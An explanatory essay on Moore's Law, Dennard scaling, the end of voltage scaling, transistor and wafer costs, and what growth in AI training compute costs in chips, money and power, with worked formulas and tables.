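# Moore's Law, more chips, and what growth in AI training compute costs

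## What it means for growth in computing to be free

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, that is, to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs become useful. From the 1970s to the mid-2000s, a buyer who wanted more computing could mostly wait for it. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical chip doubles about every two years. As long as smaller transistors also ran faster on less power, each new generation of machines did more for about the same money and power. Training compute for the largest models has grown far faster than hardware has improved, because AI developers also train on more chips and for longer. Somebody has to make, pay for and power each extra chip, so whether this growth can continue depends on how cost and energy rise with the amount of hardware.

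### Transistors, chips and clusters

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. Enough transistors, wired together in the right pattern, can add and multiply numbers. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and their wiring. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had 4,500 transistors and its Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million, according to *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008). Nvidia's Rubin, a recent AI chip, has 336 billion, according to *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

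The main chip in an ordinary computer, the central processing unit or CPU, runs varied instructions quickly and largely in sequence. An AI chip is built mainly to multiply large grids of numbers (matrices), which is most of the arithmetic in training. A matrix multiplication breaks up into many small multiplications that do not depend on one another, so many circuits can do them at once. Engineers call this parallelism, whether the circuits are on one chip or spread across many chips working on the same job. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case, Google's TPU v2 chip of 2017. Its matrix unit is a grid of 128 by 128 circuits, or 16,384. On every tick of the chip's clock, each circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 32,768 operations per tick.

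A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure speed. A chip's peak FLOP/s is its speed when every arithmetic circuit is in constant use, and it depends on how many binary digits (bits) each number takes up. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for 16-bit numbers and 17.5 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, so a quoted speed means little without the number format.

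Frontier training runs, the largest of their time by compute, need more computing power than one chip can provide, so developers run them on clusters, groups of AI chips connected by a fast network. Nvidia fits 72 Rubin chips into one rack and about 40,000 into a site with a 100-megawatt power supply. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

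Adding up the speeds of many chips overstates what they can do together, because the chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. A reader's comment under *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, gives an extreme case. A thousand computers that each manage one million FLOP/s have ten times the total speed of one computer that manages a hundred million, but the single computer will always solve many problems sooner, because those problems can't be split into separate tasks. Training can be split fairly well, though not perfectly.

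### The arithmetic of compute, money and power

The compute of a training run is a product of four things:

*C* = *N* × *F* × *u* × *T*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *F* the peak FLOP/s of each chip, *u* the utilisation (the share of peak speed the run uses) and *T* the length of the run in seconds. If *T* is in hours, *N* × *T* is the number of chip-hours the run uses. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give this formula as one of two ways for outsiders to estimate a model's training compute.

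Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, works through an example. The developers of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 0.3:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The weakest assumption is the utilisation of 0.3. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, so the true figure could be two thirds higher. Utilisation also accounts for the time chips spend waiting for each other. If doubling *N* lowers *u*, compute rises by less than double.

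The link to money is shorter:

*C* = *M* × *k*

*M* is the cost of the run in dollars, and *k* is the compute that each dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a more general form of this relation, with a function that converts investment into operations. *k* need not be constant, because a buyer of a million chips may get a discount or may drive the price up.

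Published figures usually give price-performance instead, which is speed per dollar of purchase price (FLOP/s per dollar). To convert this to *k*, suppose a chip costs *p* dollars and works for *L* seconds before its owner retires it. It performs *F* × *u* × *L* operations for *p* dollars, so *k* = (*F* ÷ *p*) × *u* × *L*, leaving aside electricity and the rest of the machine. By the same reasoning, a run that takes up a tenth of the chip's working life has an amortised cost of a tenth of the chip's price.

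For power the relation is a division:

*P* = *S* ÷ *E*

*P* is power in watts, *S* is computing speed in FLOP/s and *E* is energy efficiency in FLOP/s per watt. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site has a peak speed of 160 exaFLOP/s (160 × 10¹⁸) for 16-bit numbers, so the whole site's efficiency is 1.6 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a developer who runs the same chips for twice as long doubles both the compute and the energy used, but doesn't need a bigger connection to the grid.

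### Faster chips, cheaper computing and more computing

Faster chips, cheaper computing and more computing are separate claims, though people often treat them as one. In the formulas, faster chips mean a higher *F*, cheaper computing means a higher *k*, and more computing means a higher *C*. A developer can increase *C* without any improvement in technology.

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with the much newer GB300, scoring each operation by the number of bits it handles. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the speed. A buyer with an unchanged budget gets that 37-fold gain with fewer chips. Replacing every P100 with a GB300 gives the 200-fold gain but costs 5.5 times as much. A buyer who also buys ten times as many chips gets 2,000 times the speed at 55 times the price.

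Google's chips add the number of chips and the power. Jouppi and colleagues compare a full TPU v2 system with a full system of Ironwood chips, the 2025 generation:

| TPU v2 (2017) to Ironwood (2025) | Growth |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip | about 100× |
| Chips in one system | 36× |
| Peak speed of one system | about 3,600× |
| Speed per watt | 29.3× |
| Rated power of one system | 123× |

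The rows fit together as they should: 100 × 36 is 3,600, and 3,600 ÷ 29.3 is 123. Dividing the growth in power by the growth in the number of chips shows that each chip draws about 3.4 times as much as its predecessor did. (About half of the hundredfold gain in chip speed comes from moving to 8-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers Ironwood is about 50 times as fast as TPU v2.)

*Summary*, a forum digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, lists the massive growth of circuits' energy requirements among the signs of Moore's Law's demise. One reader asked whether this meant that energy costs had risen faster than computation, which the reader said would be incorrect. Both sides have a point. In Google's case, the power of a system rose 123-fold, while the energy for each operation at peak speed fell to about a twenty-ninth of what it had been. Which figure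 matters depends on whether the concern is the electricity supply or the efficiency of the hardware.

### Free of what?

"Free" describes the buyer's position, which *On AI and Compute* calls "passively benefiting" from improvements in computing without investing one's own capital in them. The companies that made the chips had to pay for research and increasingly expensive factories. Even when buyers don't fund a gain, it may still require other things of them.

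Growth in computing costs the buyer no extra money if next year's chip does more for the same price. It can still require more power, because a chip at the same price may need a bigger power supply and better cooling. For decades new chips mostly did not, thanks to Dennard scaling, the rule that shrinking transistors and their voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, calls the progress of that period "automatic", meaning that performance rose with manageable changes in power and without a redesign of the whole system.

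Growth in computing can also be free in the sense that it requires no extra work from programmers. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004), which popularised the phrase in its title, uses this sense. Until around 2004, old programs ran faster on each new processor without any changes to their code. Then manufacturers stopped pushing up the speed of single processors and began to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Sutter pointed out that two 3-gigahertz cores do not add up to one 6-gigahertz core. A program written as a single sequence of steps uses only one core, so programmers had to redesign their software to benefit. Larus likewise writes that the earlier improvement "benefited all software", unlike the new kind.

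A gain in computing is free if it gives a buyer more computing for the same money and power. This definition leaves out the work programmers must do to use the gain, partly because AI developers have already done much of it. Their software routinely splits training across thousands of chips, and the formulas count any remaining inefficiency in the splitting as lower utilisation. A second core that added nothing to a chip's price or power use was therefore a free gain, even though old programs could not use it. A second chip is not free, however well the software uses it, because the buyer has to pay for it and supply it with power.

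### Comparing rates of growth

Some sources give growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. Doubling every 24 months, the pace of Moore's Law, means growing by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, a year. Doubling every 5.2 months, Epoch AI's figure for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, means growing by a factor of about 5 a year. Compounded over five years, the slower rate multiplies a quantity by less than 6 and the faster rate by about 3,000.

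The Intel chips closely match the slower rate. The 8080 and the Core 2 Duo are 32 years apart, which is 16 doublings at two years each, or a factor of 65,536 (2¹⁶). The actual ratio of their transistor counts is about 64,700.

The 3,600-fold gain over eight years that Jouppi and colleagues report is compound growth of roughly 180% a year, because the eighth root of 3,600 is about 2.8. They describe it as nearly 100% a year, but doubling every year for eight years gives only a 256-fold gain.

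It is harder to say how much of a gain came from each cause. Google's systems became 3,600 times faster because chips became 100 times faster and each system used 36 times as many. The separate effects can't simply be added. Faster chips alone would have added 99 times the original speed, and more chips alone would have added 35 times, which together is far less than the actual increase of 3,599 times. Nearly all of the increase comes from the two causes multiplying each other. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. Measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2), the 100-fold gain is 6.6, the 36-fold gain is 5.2 and the total is 11.8, so faster chips account for 56% of the growth and additional chips for 44%. Any other base gives the same shares. Epoch AI divides up the growth of training compute the same way, taking the logarithm of each factor's yearly growth as a fraction of the logarithm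 of total yearly growth.

Without the additional chips, Google's system would have reached one thirty-sixth of its present speed, or less than 3%, rather than the 56% that the share might suggest.

### What the question is

Suppose a developer doubles the number of chips in a training run and changes nothing else. If utilisation, price per chip and power draw per chip stay the same, then compute, cost and total power all double. Proportional growth is the natural starting assumption, but any of these conditions can fail. Larger orders might make chips cheaper or scarcer, and utilisation might fall in a larger cluster.

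Even a strictly proportional cost matters a great deal for forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about 5 times a year, and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Spending therefore has to grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49) to make up the difference. That is close to the 3.5 times a year at which Epoch AI finds training costs rising, although the periods do not match exactly. At 3.5 times a year, costs would be about 500 times as large after five years, and progress in transistors does not guarantee that anyone will spend that much.

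In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the biggest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, which is nearly 11 times a year. Ryan Carey, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly and that rising budgets explained most of the difference. According to *On AI and Compute*, Carey concluded that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could not keep up that pace for more than about two and a half years. One reader objected that enough demand for processors would lead manufacturers to build more factories, and that higher production usually lowers the cost of each unit.

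Growth since then has been slower than OpenAI's figure, if Epoch AI's 5 times a year for language models is a fair comparison. It has still continued for years after Carey's argument might have led people to expect a halt. The reasoning about cost was sound, but it was hard to guess how much companies would be willing to spend and how much hardware the industry could make for them.

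## How smaller transistors gave more computing for the same money and power

Smaller transistors gave buyers more computing for the same money and the same power, but for different reasons. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, explained the lower cost in 1965, when he ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors allowed more computing for the same power.

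### Why the cost of each component fell

In 1965, a piece of silicon and its package cost a chip maker about the same however many components (transistors, resistors and so on) the piece carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. Moore (1965) wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that for simple circuits, the cost per component was nearly inversely proportional to the number of components. But one faulty component could ruin a whole chip, so the yield (the share of chips that worked) fell as the number of components rose. Past some point, the money lost on faulty chips exceeded the saving, and the cost per component went back up.

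A simplified model, which is not Moore's own, shows where the minimum lies. Suppose a chip costs *K* dollars to make and has *n* components, each with a small probability *q* of being faulty, and that the chip works only if every component does. Then a share of about e^(−*qn*) of the chips work, and the cost per working component is

*K* ÷ (*n* × e^(−*qn*))

The cost per component is lowest when *n* = 1/*q*. Moore put this minimum at 50 components per chip for 1965, which in the model means that 2% of components are faulty. If engineers halve the fault rate, the cheapest design has 100 components and each component costs half as much, because a working chip still costs about 2.7 × *K* but has twice as many components.

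The cost of making a chip at the best density stayed essentially constant over time, according to an article on the economics of Moore's Law from the Electrochemical Society. Moore's own forecast was slightly less optimistic. He expected that by 1970 the design with the lowest cost per component would have about 1,000 components, each costing a tenth as much to make, so a chip would carry 20 times as many components for twice the cost.

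Moore forecast that there would be 65,000 components on a chip in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it. The count started at one component in 1959 and doubled every year, so sixteen doublings gave 65,536 by 1975. He also checked that this many would fit. At the precision manufacturers already had, a transistor needed a square two thousandths of an inch across, so 65,000 of them would take up about a quarter of a square inch.

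### The change to a two-year doubling

The forecast held up well. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 among three causes. Chips were about 20 times as large, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components in the same area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components, which Moore called "cleverness". Measured in doublings, larger chips account for 27% of the growth, finer lines for 31% and cleverness for 42%.

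The densest chip of 1975, a kind of memory called a charge-coupled device, already had almost no space between its components, so Moore thought that better design could increase the number of components on a chip by at most another factor of four. He expected chip size and line width to keep improving at their old pace. Without further gains from design, the number of components would double about every two years by the end of the decade, instead of every year.

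The slowdown came immediately, although Moore had allowed five years for it because Intel had even denser charge-coupled memories nearly ready for sale. Engineers then discovered that radiation from a chip's own packaging could corrupt stored data and that these memories were especially sensitive to it, so the memories never reached the market (Moore, 1995, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*).

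### What a transistor cost

Putting more transistors on a chip lowers their cost only if the silicon itself doesn't become more expensive just as quickly. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, separates the two effects:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of silicon area × area per transistor

The area here counts only chips that work, so better yields lower the first term. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, chip makers introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. Each generation cut the smallest line width by 30%, shrinking a transistor to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area.

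Each generation also made silicon more expensive to process. Manufacturers offset most of this increase by occasionally moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make many chips at once. Moore noted that a mid-1990s machine processed no more wafers per hour than one from 1968, but each wafer had sixteen times the area. As a result, the processing cost per unit of area rose only slightly over long periods. If we treat that cost as constant, halving a transistor's area every three years makes the transistor 21% cheaper each year. In the mid-1990s the industry moved to a new generation every two years, partly because chip makers and their suppliers had begun to plan around a shared timetable. This increased the implied fall in cost to almost 30% a year.

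Memory chips did better than that for much of the period. By 1995 a buyer could get a memory chip with over four million transistors for less than the price of one transistor in 1960. Moore put the total fall in the cost of a transistor at around ten million-fold, which over 35 years is 37% a year. Flamm attributes the extra gains partly to more compact memory circuits and to stacked layers of wiring, which let designers pack transistors more tightly. (The decline did not last: Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, dates its end to 2011.)

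### Why power per unit of area stayed constant

In 1965, Moore thought it would be possible to remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip, and mentioned that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out the rules for shrinking transistors to get this result in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974).

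Nearly all modern chips use a type of transistor called a MOSFET. Its gate is an electrode separated from the silicon by a thin insulating layer, and a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a channel underneath. If engineers shorten the channel and change nothing else, the gate loses some of its control over the current. Dennard and colleagues solved this problem by dividing every dimension, including the insulator's thickness, and the voltages by the same factor, κ (kappa). They also multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Electric field strength is voltage divided by distance, so the field inside the transistor stayed the same, and the smaller device behaved like a scale model of the larger one.

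The power that a transistor uses for switching is

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

In this formula *C* is capacitance, the electric charge that the transistor and its wiring store per volt (not training compute, as in the earlier formulas). *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of times per second that the transistor switches on and off. Each cycle of charging and discharging turns an amount of energy *C* × *V*² into heat. The effect of shrinking follows in four steps:

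1. Length and width both shrink by κ, so the area shrinks by κ².
2. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator. Area shrinks by κ² and thickness by κ, so capacitance shrinks by κ.
3. The delay in switching is the time the current *I* takes to move the stored charge, or *C* × *V* ÷ *I*. The current also shrinks by κ, so the delay does too, and *f* can rise by κ.
4. The new power is (*C*/κ) × (*V*/κ)² × (κ*f*), which is *P*/κ².

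Power and area have both fallen by κ², so the power per unit of area is what it was before. A 30% cut in line width, the usual step from one generation to the next, corresponds to a κ of about 1.4 (more exactly, the square root of 2):

| Quantity | Changes by a factor of | With κ ≈ 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 2 |
| Switching speed | κ | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
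| Energy per switching cycle | 1/κ³ | 0.35 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |
| Switching per unit of area | κ³ | 2.8 |

A new generation could therefore do 2.8 times as much switching with the same area and power, and for about the same money, since the cost of processing each unit of area was nearly constant. The lower voltage was essential to keeping power the same. If speed had risen by a factor of 1.4 with no change in voltage, each transistor would have used as much power as before, and twice as many transistors would have doubled the power per unit of area.

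Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors of a conventional size and others scaled down with κ = 5. They measured the current through each at a range of voltages. When they plotted the smaller device's results on scales reduced by a factor of five, the two sets of curves were quite similar. They suspected the exact match in current was partly luck, because other measurements showed that electrons moved about 10% less freely in the scaled-down silicon.

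They also identified two things that would not improve with scaling. A wire that is κ times shorter, narrower and thinner has κ times the resistance, which cancels out its lower capacitance. Signals therefore take as long to travel along it as before, even though the transistors have become faster. Smaller transistors also don't turn off more sharply, so lowering the voltage lets more current leak through transistors that are meant to be off. This leakage helped end voltage scaling in the mid-2000s.

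Horowitz, Alon and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chip makers never followed the rules completely. Even if they had, power would have stayed constant per unit of area, not per chip. Larger chips, one of Moore's three causes of growth, would still have used more power, because doubling a chip's area at the same power density doubles its power.

Smaller transistors used less energy per switch, but the power used by a whole chip still rose because the number of transistors grew faster. The National Research Council's *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* (1997) reports that over nearly four decades, the energy for one switching operation fell about 100,000-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about 100 million-fold. If every transistor had still switched as often as the first ones did, a chip would have used a thousand times the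 energy. The actual increase was smaller because most transistors on a large chip, especially a memory chip, are idle at any given moment. The price range of chips, by contrast, stayed almost constant throughout.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's Law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the added transistors would eventually have produced enough heat to melt the chip. This is convincing for the years when clock speeds were also rising. But transistor counts kept growing after voltage scaling ended, so growth in the count alone cannot depend entirely on Dennard scaling.

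The rising speed of transistors may also explain why many people remember Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months. Moore said he never gave that figure. In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he credited it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with their increasing speed to predict computer performance. Under Dennard's rules, a 2.8-fold gain every two years is a doubling every 16 months, slightly faster than House's estimate. Flamm instead traces the 18-month figure to new memory chips, which held four times as many bits every three years.

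### Why old programs ran faster

More switching helps a buyer only if software can use it. Sutter lists three ways processor designers sped up programs without anyone rewriting them: higher clock speeds, better execution of instructions and larger caches. All three work on programs that run as a single sequence of steps.

A processor's clock sets how fast it works through instructions. When mainstream processors went from 500 megahertz to 3 gigahertz, an old program performed the same steps in less time. Smaller transistors helped make this possible because they switch faster.

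The other two methods used the additional transistors. Some went into circuits that started one instruction before the previous one had finished, predicted which branch of a program would come next, or carried out several instructions in the same clock cycle. These circuits overlapped work within a program written as a sequence, so the programmer did not have to identify which work could overlap. Other transistors went into the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip itself. Fetching data from main memory often took 10 to 50 times as long as fetching it from the cache, so a program whose data fitted in the cache ran much faster.

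Sutter's team learned how much this mattered when they moved a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to a 64-bit processor. The new processor was faster, but each memory address took up twice as much space, so the compiler's data grew. The extra time spent waiting for memory almost exactly cancelled out the gain.

Users did not always notice the progress, because software usually used up the extra speed by doing more work or by doing the old work less efficiently. Programmers of the time joked that "Andy giveth, and Bill taketh away", referring to Andy Grove of Intel and Bill Gates of Microsoft.

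### Who paid for it

Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's Law says the number of transistors on a chip doubles "with minimal rise in cost". This refers to the cost of a chip and excludes the cost of setting up production, which rose enormously.

Rock's law, which Moore attributed to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law*, 2025). *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies the same rate to the cost of the industry's tools, but tool costs appear to have risen faster. A typical machine cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first production line in 1968, and in 1995 Moore expected the figure to reach $12 million within a couple of years. That is a thousandfold rise in about 29 years, or a doubling every 2.9 years before adjusting for inflation.

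Rock's law has fit factory costs less well in recent decades. Moore expected construction of the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998. If the cost had doubled every four years from then, a plant would have cost more than $300 billion by 2025, but Conversable Economist puts the cost of an advanced plant at somewhat over $10 billion. Even if the true figure is several times higher, costs have grown far more slowly than the law implies.

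Research costs rose as well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. Chip density kept doubling at a steady pace, but maintaining that pace came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher was about one eighteenth as productive.

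A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether a steady rate of doubling is the right yardstick. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", and it suggests that the research cost of each transistor fell enormously. But it doesn't change the number of researchers, and companies still had to pay them.

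Buyers hardly noticed these costs because the industry spread them over a rapidly growing number of chips. A factory costs nearly as much to build whether or not it is busy. Moore's 1995 estimates were for a plant that starts 5,000 wafers a week, and plants under construction at the time cost over $2 billion. Over five years, such a plant would process 1.3 million wafers, and each would have to recover about $1,500 of the cost of the building and its machines, or about $3,000 if the plant ran at half capacity. Putting more transistors on each wafer reduces the cost per transistor further. Even if factories had followed Rock's law and doubled in cost every four years, the number of transistors on each chip would have quadrupled in that time, so a plant selling the same number of chips would have needed to recover half as much per transistor.

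A company also pays for research and design only once, however many chips it sells. Spreading these costs over more chips only helps if buyers want the extra chips. Moore credited much of the industry's progress to a "fantastically elastic market", in which people bought so much more when prices fell that total spending rose. If the price of a transistor halves and buyers take three times as many, revenue grows by half, and the industry can afford the next factory.

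Separating chip design from manufacturing also helped. As factories became too expensive for most chip companies, many left manufacturing to foundries, which make chips that other companies design. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC can keep its machines busy by combining orders from customers whose demand rises and falls at different times. Nvidia could concentrate on designing processors without owning a factory.

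Moore doubted that the semiconductor industry's sales could keep up with its costs. In 1986 its sales had been about 0.1% of the world's economic output. If the trend continued, they would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025, which he thought was clearly impossible. Capital costs were already rising much faster than revenue, and there was little left to gain from improving yields or keeping machines busier. By 1995 he had come to believe that the industry's finances would determine the pace of technical progress.

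## Why those gains weakened

The benefits of shrinking transistors weakened in two steps. In the mid-2000s, the voltage chips run on almost stopped falling, so each new generation of transistors used more power for the same chip area. Around 2012, the cost of a transistor stopped falling at its old pace, at least for most buyers. Between those dates, buyers still got more computing for the same money, but it used more power.

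### Why voltage stopped falling

Transistors leak current because they never turn off completely. A transistor conducts well once its gate voltage passes a level called the threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls only gradually, at room temperature by at most a factor of ten for each 60 millivolt drop in gate voltage. This limit comes from physics, as *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016) points out, and it applies to transistors of any size.

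If the threshold is 400 millivolts, the leakage with the gate at zero is 6.7 factors of ten below the current at the threshold. Dennard's rules divide the threshold by 1.4, to about 286 millivolts, which leaves only 4.8 factors of ten. Each switched-off transistor therefore leaks about 80 times as much. Chip makers could tolerate such increases while leakage was tiny, but by the mid-2000s they no longer could.

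Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage doesn't work for long either, because a transistor slows down as the two get closer. Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, writes that performance suffers significantly below about half a volt. Chip makers found ways to reduce leakage, such as better insulating materials and the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can wrap around it. These let transistors keep shrinking, but voltage did not go back to falling as it had before.

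The formula for switching power, *C* × *V*² × *f*, shows the effect of a fixed voltage. The table compares one generation of shrinking, with κ ≈ 1.4, under Dennard's rules (first column) and without the fall in voltage:

| Changes by a factor of | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
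| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Switching per unit of area | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |

Even at a constant clock speed, each shrink multiplies power per unit of area by 1.4, because there are twice as many transistors and each uses only 30% less power. *The bright side of dark silicon* similarly reports that each shrink allows twice as many cores but improves energy efficiency only by a factor of the square root of 2. At that rate, a chip of the same size would draw 5.7 times the power after five generations.

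A designer who can't exceed the old power budget could run 71% of the transistors at full speed after one generation, 50% after two and 35% after three. The designer could instead slow the clock or use the new transistors for circuits that rarely switch, such as cache.

### From faster clocks to more cores

Clock speeds stalled in 2003 and 2004, according to Flamm, because faster chips had become too hot to cool cheaply. Intel shipped no processor above 4 gigahertz for more than a decade afterwards. IBM used advanced cooling to run a mainframe processor at 5.5 gigahertz in 2012, but its successors ran slower. Flamm also tracked how fast Intel's desktop processors ran standard test programs one at a time. On programs that work mainly with whole numbers, speed rose by 58% a year in the late 1990s, about a third a year until 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

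Manufacturers turned to multiple cores because slower cores do more work per watt. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, power rises with the cube of clock speed. Two cores at 80% speed then draw about 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³) and can do 1.6 times the work.

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how long adding cores could keep up the old rate of progress. They used two sets of projections for transistors over five generations of shrinking, one from the industry's official roadmap and one more cautious. In the cautious set, voltage falls by 16% in total, compared with 82% under Dennard's rules. They also collected data on 152 real processors and used the best recent designs to estimate the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs. The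 software was 12 test programs designed for parallel computers, in which between 75% and 99.99% of the work could run in parallel, depending on the program.

They then filled an imaginary chip with cores, one at a time, within fixed limits of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres. They stopped when they reached either limit, or when doubling the number of cores would have sped the program up by less than 10%. They counted any leftover area as dark silicon, the part of a chip that has to stay switched off.

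Even under the optimistic roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark, or powered off, at the 22-nanometre generation, and more than half at 8 nanometres. The programs would run 7.9 times as fast after five generations, compared with 32 times if their speed doubled each generation. Esmaeilzadeh said in an interview that the cautious projections gave only a 3.7-fold gain over ten years (Muehlhauser 2013, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*).

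These results reflect a shortage of parallel work as well as a shortage of power, because the stopping rule leaves silicon dark when the program has no use for it. A simpler calculation in the same study puts the maximum speed-up for ideal programs at 59-fold with the roadmap's projections and 11.3-fold with the cautious ones. Matrix multiplication is much closer to this ideal than most of the test programs were, so the 7.9-fold figure is too low for AI chips if the roadmap was right about transistors. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought it was wrong, noting a consensus that the power efficiency it projected was unlikely.

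The study also assumed a fixed power budget, which makers of AI chips did not keep to. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site for 40,000 Rubin chips works out to 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling, networking and everything else. Flamm reports that by 2018 owners of ordinary PCs were already noticing the power limit, because their machines slowed down or idled some cores when a heavy task tried to use them all.

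Adding cores was more expensive than the free gains of the Dennard years but cheaper than buying more chips. While transistors were still getting cheaper, a chip with twice as many cores cost about the same as its predecessor. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, it drew about 1.4 times the power, whereas a second chip would have doubled both the price and the power. Splitting software across cores was also expensive because, as Flamm notes, quality-adjusted software prices have fallen much more slowly than processor prices. Under Amdahl's law, if 5% of a program's work must run in sequence, adding cores can never make it more than 20 times as fast.

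### What a transistor costs now

For the buyer of a chip, the cost of manufacturing is

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ working transistors per wafer

Chip makers usually offset higher processing costs by moving to larger wafers, but they last did so around 2002. They expected to move from 300 to 450 millimetres at the 22-nanometre generation, but never did. Meanwhile, each wafer needed more processing steps. For example, when patterns became too fine for the available light, manufacturers had to pattern some layers in several passes.

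Generation names such as "5 nm" once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now just labels. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives prices for 2020 from a model by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At 7 nm, a wafer cost $9,346 and a large chip $233. At 5 nm, the wafer cost $16,988 and the chip $238. Those prices imply about 40 chips per wafer at 7 nm and 71 at 5 nm, which makes sense if the chip shrinks but keeps the same number of transistors. The wafer therefore cost 82% more but held 78% more working transistors, so each transistor cost 2% more.

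A difference this small is well within the error of the estimate. Jones (2020), whose company sells competing cost models, argues in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that CSET's 5 nm price is too high because CSET applied the same profit margin to every generation. Foundries earn less on new generations and more on old ones whose equipment they have already written off. If the 5 nm price were 10% too high, the cost per transistor would have fallen by 8% instead, which is still far less than the earlier halving.

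| Generation | Reported wafer price | Rise over the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | $9,346 | |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 82% |
| 3 nm | $20,000 to $27,000 | 18% to 59% |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | 11% to 50% |
| A16 | $45,000 (rumoured) | 50% |

The 3 nm and 2 nm prices come from TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025), and the price for A16, the generation TSMC plans after 2 nm, comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. The last column is also the break-even point, because a new generation makes transistors cheaper only if the number of working transistors on a wafer rises by a larger percentage than the price. The two reports TrendForce cites both give a price of about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer but differ on the price of a 3 nm wafer. To break even, TSMC would need to fit 50% more working transistors on a 2 nm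 wafer if a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, but only 11% more if it costs $27,000.

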